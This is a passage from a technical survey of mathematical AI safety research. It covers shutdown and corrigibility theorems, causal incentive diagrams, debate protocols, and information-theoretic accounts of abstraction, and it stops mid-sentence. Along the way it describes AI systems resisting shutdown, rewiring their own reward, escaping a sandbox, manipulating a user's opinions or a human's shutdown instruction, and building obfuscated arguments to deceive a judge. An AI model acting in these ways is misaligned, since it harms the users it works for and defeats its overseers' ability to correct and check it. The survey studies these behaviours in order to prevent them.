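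Thornley has therefore proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and others trained such agents on small grids, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to collect coins almost as well as possible for each length, while choosing almost randomly between lengths. The researchers measured this randomness by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit for an agent that chooses each of two lengths half the time.

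Thorstad objects that longer histories are often better for everyone. If an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one, choosing between them at random earns it 50.5 coins on average. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the researchers compare it only with the best result for the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise this difference. Whether the lower average is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, which the theorems don't establish.

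Another approach is to look for a reward that produces corrigible behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet its five criteria for corrigibility across a certain class of partially observable environments. The class includes environments where an agent can rewire its own reward to a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. If ordinary rewards never exceed 1 a step and the discount factor is 0.9, ordinary behaviour can earn at most 10 in total, rewiring earns more than 18 from the next step onwards, and shutdown earns nothing. The result depends on tampering being possible and this profitable, and it doesn't rule out designs that keep safety separate from the task reward.

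*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to each action in a game where an AI helps a human. It requires, among other things, that preferences about the instruction and preferences about the rest of the action don't affect each other. Otherwise, the AI could have a reason to change the instruction to get a better result elsewhere.

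*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Thornley and gives an AI the goal of being shut down. A sandbox keeps the AI from pressing its own off button. The paper's informal theorem concludes that people would never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, on four assumptions:

1. Any AI with those capabilities, and some weaker ones, could escape the sandbox.
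2. Capabilities grow gradually enough that people build one of the weaker AIs first.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is a short argument by contradiction. The third assumption requires the AI to have learned the intended goal, and the fourth is about people rather than AI. More mathematics would not establish either assumption.

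### Causal graphs and d-separation

The models so far list an agent's actions and payoffs. A causal graph instead shows which variables directly affect which others, and can reveal an incentive even when the numerical details are unknown. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions alone, so it can change the variable's effects but not its causes.

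A rule called d-separation determines when information about one variable can tell an observer something about another. It checks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point, and a path carries no information if it contains any of the following:

- a chain X → W → Y in which the observer knows W;
- a fork X ← W → Y in which the observer knows W;
- a collider X → W ← Y in which the observer knows neither W nor any of its effects.

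Two variables are d-separated if no path between them carries information. The least intuitive case is the collider, a variable that two others both affect. Seeing the result of one fair coin toss doesn't help you predict another, but if you also know whether the two match, you can work out one from the other.

A causal influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to the graph. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe before deciding. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that predicts students' university grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender affects neither the school nor the grade. Gender is d-separated from the accuracy of the prediction, so a system that predicts as well as possible can ignore it.

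Once the system knows a student's school, learning the student's race would not improve the prediction. But a change in race could change the school and hence the predicted grade. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to the variable. Their test deletes the arrows from useless observations and checks whether a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision. There is such a path from race, and removing the system's access to the school breaks it. Designers would want a system to have a response incentive for its shutdown button.

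### An incentive to change the user

Another of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The system sees a model of the user's original opinions before it chooses:

original opinions → model of opinions → **posts** → later opinions → **clicks**

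There are also arrows from original opinions to later opinions and from posts straight to clicks.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. This incentive is possible exactly when the graph has a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Later opinions are on such a path from the posts to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing them. Original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't control them because no directed path leads to them from the posts.

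Suppose a moderate user clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5 and on a provocative one with probability 0.4. Seeing the provocative post makes the user more extreme, which raises the probability of clicking on it to 0.7, so a system that maximises clicks chooses that post. If the user saw the provocative post but had the opinions they would have had after the calm one, the probability of a click would be 0.4 instead of 0.7. This difference means that the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

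Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the original user. The calm post now scores 0.5 and the provocative one 0.4, so the system chooses the calm post. No path runs from later opinions to the reward, but the system still has an incentive to choose posts the user would like. The fix fails if the prediction model learns from users whom earlier posts have already changed, because their new opinions then affect the reward.

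The incentive is possible only if the graph has a suitable path. At least one choice of numbers then produces it, but the real system might have other numbers. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues prove the test correct for a single decision, assuming that designers know which variables affect which others. That assumption is more realistic for a reward that the designers wrote themselves than for the opinions of millions of users.

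*Human Control* (2023) applies the same tools to shutdown. In its diagram, an AI's first decision affects a human's instruction, which affects the AI's second decision, whether to obey. That decision affects whether the AI shuts down, and finally the human's utility. If we treat the second decision as a fixed rule and reward the AI for continuing to run, the human's instruction lies on a path from the first decision to the reward, so the AI may gain by manipulating what the human asks for. The diagram has separate nodes for obeying and shutting down because an AI could obey while systems it has created keep running.

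### When the graph contains several agents

In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision and each utility belongs to one player. A player's best policy can depend on the other players' policies, so the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

The off-switch game has two decisions, the robot's and the human's. The human knows *U* and sees what the robot proposes, so she can choose her best rule without knowing how the robot decides, but the robot needs to know her rule to choose well. We can therefore solve her decision first and then the robot's, which gives the value of 6 calculated earlier. A version of d-separation finds such dependencies from the graph. If each player's best rule depends on the other's, as when two players move at the same time, we have to solve for both together.

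An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. Suppose the human plans to reject every proposal. Asking would then earn the robot 0, so it acts without asking, for an average of 2. The human gains nothing by changing her plan, since the robot never asks. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer the one worth 6. Game theorists exclude it with a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires each plan to be the best one at every point where a player might have to use it. The human's plan fails this condition because a rational human would allow an action worth 10 if the robot did ask.

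*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends this to repeated choices. At each step, an AI acts on its own or asks for oversight, and the original off-switch game is the one-step case. Part of the analysis assumes a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing policy. When players share a reward, their total reward is such a function. In a finite game of this kind, players who take turns improving their policies eventually reach an equilibrium, but they may stop at 2 instead of reaching 6.

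If the human has to communicate what she wants, the problem becomes a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message that the other interprets. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, used this model for a human with limited rationality. They confirmed that the AI will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also studied cases where sending a message reduces the human's utility and cases where she can't compare some of the options.

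### Which courses are enough

To follow the power-seeking theorems, a reader needs basic probability, a course on Markov decision processes or reinforcement learning, and enough linear algebra to recognise a permutation matrix. Some proofs also take limits as the discount factor approaches 1. The main off-switch result requires only expected values, and its extension to human error adds normal distributions and a little calculus.

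One course in causality should cover structural models, interventions and d-separation, and one in game theory should cover Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection and games with private information. These two courses are enough to read most of the work above and to apply the incentive tests to a new system. Proving that a graphical test can't be improved is harder, because for every graph the test flags, you have to construct an example in which the incentive is present. Thornley's theorems need little calculation but require careful reasoning about preferences, so a philosophy student who has studied decision theory may be better prepared for them than a mathematician who hasn't.

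## Where do complexity theory and cryptography enter?

In the off-switch game, deferring to a human helps only if she judges well enough. Judging well is harder when an AI's work is too long or complicated for anyone to check. Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, and researchers use it to work out when a weak judge can supervise a strong AI. A first course in the subject is enough to follow the main theorems about debate, but some newer results also use online learning or cryptography.

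### Complexity classes and interactive proofs

Complexity theorists ask how the cost of solving a problem grows with the length *n* of the input. A polynomial cost, such as *n*², counts as manageable. An exponential one, such as 2^*n*, does not. Four classes of problem matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

- **P:** a program can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- **NP:** a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku.
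- **PSPACE:** a program can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns.
- **NEXP:** a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover whom it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but he can only guess if they are the same, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

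Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning one prover with unlimited computing power. His theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that it fails for computations that consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions, such as human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that if the result depends on every one of a million unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all. Adding a second prover who competes with the first removes this difficulty.

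### One wrong number in a million

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems. For example, debate can help a human judge when two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of 1,048,576 numbers.

Suppose the numbers add up to 5,000,000, but Alice claims 5,000,007. Bob objects, so Alice has to state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that her two sums add up to 5,000,007. At least one of them must be wrong, because the correct sums add up to 5,000,000. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After 20 halvings, they are arguing about a single number. The judge looks it up and sees that Alice's value is wrong. The judge has done only 20 additions and read one number out of more than a million. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked.

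Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below 2^*n*. The range contains exponentially many numbers, but the judge only has to test one of them.

Their general theorem treats the judge as a polynomial-time program *H*. A judge who answers question *q* alone can handle problems in P. If Alice can offer a solution for the judge to check, they can handle NP. With replies and counter-replies, Alice can win exactly when

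∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

which means that she has a first statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. Every PSPACE problem can take this form, by a standard textbook result. So for each one there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

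"Optimal play" assumes that both debaters always find their best move, however much computation it takes. Bob needs about a million additions to dispute the sum, but he might need exponential time to dispute the number of primes. The theorem also assumes that the judge never misapplies the rule, and it doesn't show that training would produce optimal debaters. Irving and colleagues say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments can settle whether it is in a given setting.

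Halving can also settle disputes about a long computation if Alice states what was in the computer's memory at the midpoint. But when the memory is too large for the judge to read, she can only describe it vaguely, and she can later change what she meant. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, deals with this through cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that can't communicate with one another.

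In an example adapted from theirs, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second count, Alice says that "between" includes 5. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says that it excludes 5. But a copy of Alice that doesn't know which objection Bob will raise has to choose one meaning, and either choice makes part of her argument false. Cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, because the copies' answers act like an exponentially long document that Alice has to fix in advance. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

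### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose Bob has seen the correct total in a reliable table but has no time to add up the halves. He then knows that Alice is wrong, but not where the error is. If only one number is wrong and he picks halves at random, his chance of reaching that number is 1 in 1,048,576.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but no known efficient method finds them. A dishonest debater can pick some number *X* and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

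Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried by their experiments with people debating physics questions. For every question they studied, they could construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't tell apart from an honest one. Honest arguments can also be long, and an honest debater may also be unable to rule out a mistake in them. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because if an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, 100 random checks miss the flaw 99% of the time.

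The paper concludes that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. This class is like NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE, and most later work on debate tries to extend the range of problems for which the judge can trust the answer.

### Doubly-efficient debate

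One solution, the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, has Alice write out all *T* steps of a computation. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because Bob can check every written step himself.

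People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem allows for random answers. Suppose that changing the probability of every human answer by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final result by at most *K* points. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*², and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, a rate that repetition can raise. Since *K* can be as large as *T*, this saves work only when *K* is well below √*T*. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although the researchers' machine-checked version uses different constants.

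Both theorems assume that the debaters can predict human answers accurately and that Alice can write out a complete argument that a person with enough time could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human answers are wrong on some questions. The second assumption may be the more serious restriction. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument that humans can check may be far too long to write out even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters could split claims into subclaims, as with the sum, and explore only part of the argument, but then a dishonest debater can obfuscate again.

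### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, he assigns a probability to each subclaim. Alice then picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. The subclaim is three times as likely to be true as false, so she gains nothing on average.

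The main theorem depends on stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning the majority means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. With *d* levels of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

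- **Honest provers do well.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *ρ*-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Dishonest provers don't.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and keeps her average reward below 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

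The second part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may cost an honest Alice her reward but doesn't help a dishonest one.

The sum is an example of an argument the protocol handles badly. The total is right only if both halves are right, so *ρ* is 2. The reward gap between truth and lies shrinks roughly as 1/*ρ*^*d*, so with 20 halvings, training would need about a million debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than picking halves at random. Long mathematical proofs have the same problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing them to a proof assistant. The protocol suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive.

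Even there, the amount of computation could be a problem. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. UK AISI lists reducing such factors, or proving it impossible, as an open problem. It also asks whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination, which this one leaves out.

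A reader needs some online convex optimisation to follow the proof. The proof constructs Bob by gradient descent, correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because it uses the correct answers. It shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would still have to find one. The guarantee holds on average over questions and assumes that the human answers at the end are right.

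An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. Three of the authors found the mistake and fixed it, and readers should use the corrected version dated July 2026. It is still unknown whether some stability condition of this kind is necessary.

### How much the judge reads, and what errors cost

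*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the disputed computation is a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits, then the gate's value and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For every problem that debates of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. This theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters. The judge's reading time therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than the debaters' limits.

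In some cases a second debater isn't necessary. Chen and colleagues constructed proofs with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If that fraction is 1%, the verifier only needs to detect when more than 1% of the answers are false, and 500 random checks will then find at least one false answer more than 99% of the time. The protocols also have to ensure that the prover asked the oracle the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Another of their protocols needs only one query, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, which human judgement is unlikely to be.

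These theorems all take the judge's rule as given. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the rule from the judge's verdicts. It constructs problems that opposing debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. In other problems it constructs, the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels eventually add only about *k* mistakes. Ignoring constants, if *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of debates, the debaters could be wrong in 10%. Natural problems may be easier than these specially constructed ones. But people do misjudge debates, so this sensitivity to wrong verdicts seems a more pressing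 problem than any remaining inefficiency in the protocols.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, studies how to estimate a neural network's behavior when a full proof would be impossibly long. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection.

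Suppose two bits in a circuit are each 1 half the time, and a gate outputs 1 when both are 1. With no other information, we estimate that the gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If someone then shows that the second bit always equals the first, the estimate rises to a half, and if the second is always the opposite, it falls to zero. A heuristic argument like this differs from a valid proof in that a new observation can always overturn it. ARC hopes to use such estimates for failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

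This works only if surprising behaviour in a network has an explanation that somebody can check. Eric Neyman turned a version of this idea into the computational no-coincidence conjecture in 2025. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits on 3*n* bits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Here the surprising behaviour is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

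When *n* is 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of their outputs has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly e^(−1024), which is less than 1 in 10^440. A circuit with none almost certainly has some special structure.

Neyman conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with this unlikely property, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The 1% allowance matters because a checker that never made mistakes would provide short proofs that unsolvable instances of NP problems have no solution, and most complexity theorists believe that such proofs don't always exist.

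Even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that an explanation exists. ARC would still need an efficient way to find one for a trained network, perhaps by building it up during training. Working on the conjecture requires a good understanding of circuits, NP and randomness, but hardly any machine learning.

### Hardness assumptions

A hardness assumption is an unproved statement that no sufficiently fast algorithm exists for some problem. Researchers rely on such assumptions because they are extremely difficult to prove. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in February 2026 that the best known lower bound on circuit size for any explicit problem in NP was about 5*n* gates for *n*-bit inputs, while people expect the hardest problems in NP to require exponentially many.

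The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE needs no hardness assumption, but the RSA-2048 example of obfuscation works only if factoring is hard. Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols are secure against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. Others rest on cryptographic assumptions and are secure only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time, but they require less work from the verifier. Cryptographic assumptions also imply that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would reveal.

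Widely accepted assumptions can turn out to be false. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard ones in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplifies and strengthens a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps. They reduced the exponent to 1.9992. Under the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes essentially *n*³ steps. They reduced that exponent to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement would save only about 1% of the steps, even without any overhead. But lower bounds that rested only on these hypotheses are now unsupported.

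None of the debate theorems depends on either hypothesis, and the refutations don't show that factoring is easy or that P equals NP. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results for robust bandits, for example, assume only that P and NP differ, so the refutations don't affect them. Before relying on a conditional theorem, a reader needs to check which assumption it uses and whether that assumption has been refuted.

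## How does information theory describe abstractions and the structure of agents?

A debate judge can evaluate an AI's claims only if the two share concepts. Human values raise the same problem. People care about friends, health and forests, which are concepts in their models of the world, and an AI may not have matching ones. Researchers use information theory, which measures uncertainty and how much one variable reveals about another, to work out when two minds' concepts must match. They also use it in some selection theorems, which are results about the internal structure that any agent must have if it performs well enough.

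John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds in the same environment will converge on the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information needed to predict distant things. One example in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* is the speed of a sled, which nobody needs to calculate atom by atom. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI probably has a concept of a forest, and the remaining problem is to find it. If it is false, an instruction about forests might correspond to nothing in the AI's model. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on this agenda.

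### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is its average surprise:

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

The conditional entropy H(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains after learning *Y*, and it is zero exactly when *Y* determines *X*. The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*) is the average reduction in uncertainty about *X* from learning *Y*. It is symmetric in *X* and *Y*, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

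Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 75% of the time and the other half 25%. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it twice. Before the first toss, heads and tails are equally likely on the second, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the first toss is heads, the coin is probably the first kind, and the chance of heads again is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The entropy of the second toss falls to 0.954 bits, as it would after tails, so the mutual information between the tosses is 0.046 bits. But somebody who already knows the kind of coin learns nothing about the second toss from the first. The tosses are conditionally independent given the kind of coin, which means their conditional mutual information is zero.

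### Natural latents

A latent variable is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the kind of coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts of the system are independent given the latent.
- **Redundancy:** each part on its own determines the latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. We can measure it from any moderately large region, and once we know it, the detailed states of well-separated regions are nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell use two errors to measure how closely a variable approximates a natural latent. For a system with two parts, the mediation error is the mutual information between the parts given the latent, and the redundancy error is the entropy of the latent given one part.

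Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times, and its bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The first 500 tosses and the last 500 share about 3.4 bits of information. Given the bias, they share none. Either half also reveals the bias approximately, usually to within about 0.02. But the exact bias is a number with infinitely many digits, which 500 tosses cannot determine, so it fails the redundancy condition. A coarser latent does better on redundancy and worse on mediation, as these approximate figures show:

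| Latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | Infinite | 0 |
| Which tenth of the range contains the bias | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Whether the coin favours heads | 0.06 bits | 2.5 bits |

If the coin comes from the bag with only two kinds, both errors are almost zero, because 500 tosses are more than enough to identify its kind. Natural latents therefore suit distinct categories better than continuous quantities.

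Some systems, such as two single tosses of a coin from the bag, have no exact natural latent. Every combination of heads and tails is possible, so any variable that each toss determines on its own must be constant, and a constant doesn't make the tosses independent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist and that the interesting ones are usually approximate.

### Translating between two minds

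Their main theorem concerns two latents. If *M* satisfies mediation with an error of at most *ε*_med, and *R* satisfies redundancy with an error of at most *ε*_red, then

H(*R* | *M*) ≤ *ε*_med + 2*ε*_red.

So when the errors are small, *M* nearly determines *R*. When the errors are zero, each of the parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ determines *R*, and the parts are independent given *M*. *R* is therefore independent of itself given *M*, which is possible only if *M* determines *R*.

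With errors and two parts, the proof takes three steps:

1. The uncertainty about *R* given *M* splits into what *X*₁ reveals and what it leaves: H(*R* | *M*) = I(*R*; *X*₁ | *M*) + H(*R* | *X*₁, *M*). The second term is at most *ε*_red, because extra information never increases average uncertainty.
2. The first term is at most I(*R*, *X*₂; *X*₁ | *M*), which the chain rule splits into I(*X*₂; *X*₁ | *M*) + I(*R*; *X*₁ | *X*₂, *M*).
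3. The first of these is at most *ε*_med. The second is at most H(*R* | *X*₂), which is at most *ε*_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 coin tosses. The median of the first batch, *R*, shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about *R*. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so by the theorem the bias determines *R* to within about 0.12 bits. The bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so it is better to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two halves than as 1,000 separate parts.

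Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each uses a latent that makes those parts independent conditional on it. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must determine it, whatever latent he chose. Only a natural latent guarantees this translation. Bob could use either part itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so each part alone must determine Alice's latent.

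Alice could be a person and Bob an AI. They have to agree on how to divide the relevant piece of the world into parts, though they may disagree about the rest. An earlier essay argued that natural abstractions depend on the observer, and *Abstractions are not Natural* criticises the hypothesis on similar grounds. The theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it takes the division into parts as given. It also doesn't identify which of the AI's internal variables corresponds to which human word, and finding out could be most of the work.

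### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but many systems have structure at several levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) describes how to organise information into many concepts at once. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, compares these concepts to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks some questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible, whichever questions visitors ask.

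Suppose *A*, *B* and *S* are independent random bits. The answer to the first question consists of *A* and *S*, and the answer to the second consists of *B* and *S*.

| Notebooks | Bits fetched for one question | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One for each bit | 2 | 3 |
| One containing everything | 3 | 3 |
| One for each question, with *S* in both | 2 | 4 |

No arrangement can use fewer bits than the entropy of the answers, which is 2 bits for either question alone and 3 bits for both. The first arrangement reaches this limit in each case, so it is a perfect condensation. In ordinary compression only the total length matters, so the second arrangement would be just as good.

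Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree. Each latent, together with the broader latents above it, determines its counterpart in the other condensation. *A summary of condensation* shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. It also gives an example in which points fall into four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has one latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape that all the clusters share.

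Perfect condensation requires each observation alone to determine all the latents that contribute to it. Even this simple example fails the condition, because one point only roughly locates the centre of its cluster. *Research directions in condensation* relaxes the condition so that a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough set of observations. Eisenstat's example uses observations that each combine the rolls of several biased dice, and he would like less artificial examples. Pictures are harder because their concepts can overlap in scale. The shape of a tree and the shape of its branches are separate concepts, but a sample of points that misses a branch may also give a poor idea of the whole tree.

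### What the good regulator theorem leaves out

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains the best-known early selection theorem. A regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy.

Suppose that in the same weather a thermostat sometimes turns on the heating and sometimes doesn't, and the room ends up at different temperatures as a result. Always choosing the response that leads to whichever of these temperatures is already more common overall would make the outcome more predictable, so the thermostat was not optimal. An optimal regulator randomises only between responses that have the same result. The simplest optimal regulator doesn't randomise at all, so its response is a function of the system's state.

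The theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulators respond as a function of the system's state, and a function can be constant. If the task is to keep a lamp off whatever the weather, a regulator that never touches the switch always succeeds, and its response has no mutual information with the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes the same criticism, and adds that a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F also achieves low entropy. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but they dismissed those as unnecessarily complex, and that objection does not apply to a regulator that does nothing.

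Later work has not repaired the original claim. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that every good regulator has a model in a different sense of the word, but this model may be trivial and depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the original premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

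### Robust agents and causal models

Newer theorems rely on stronger assumptions about the agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes one decision and still does nearly as well as possible after a wide range of changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. They prove that, in almost all such problems, its decisions reveal an approximate causal graph of everything that affects its utility, along with the probabilities. When the agent's regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret.

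For example, suppose an agent has to predict whether an overheated machine will fail, and the true probability of failure is 0.8. Researchers tell the agent that, with probability *q*, somebody will first fix the machine so that it can't fail. The best prediction is "failure" while (1 − *q*) × 0.8 is above 0.5. An optimal agent therefore changes its prediction at *q* = 0.375, and anyone who sees it switch can calculate the 0.8. Repeating the test at a normal temperature shows whether heat affects the chance of failure. The general proof also relies on finding the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

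The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment and that the best decision depends on the environment. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the agent is robust to changes in every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model.

### General agents and world models

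In a second theorem, the agent pursues many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy.
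- It can pursue any goal made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences.
- Its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

An observer who knows only the agent's policy can then estimate every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

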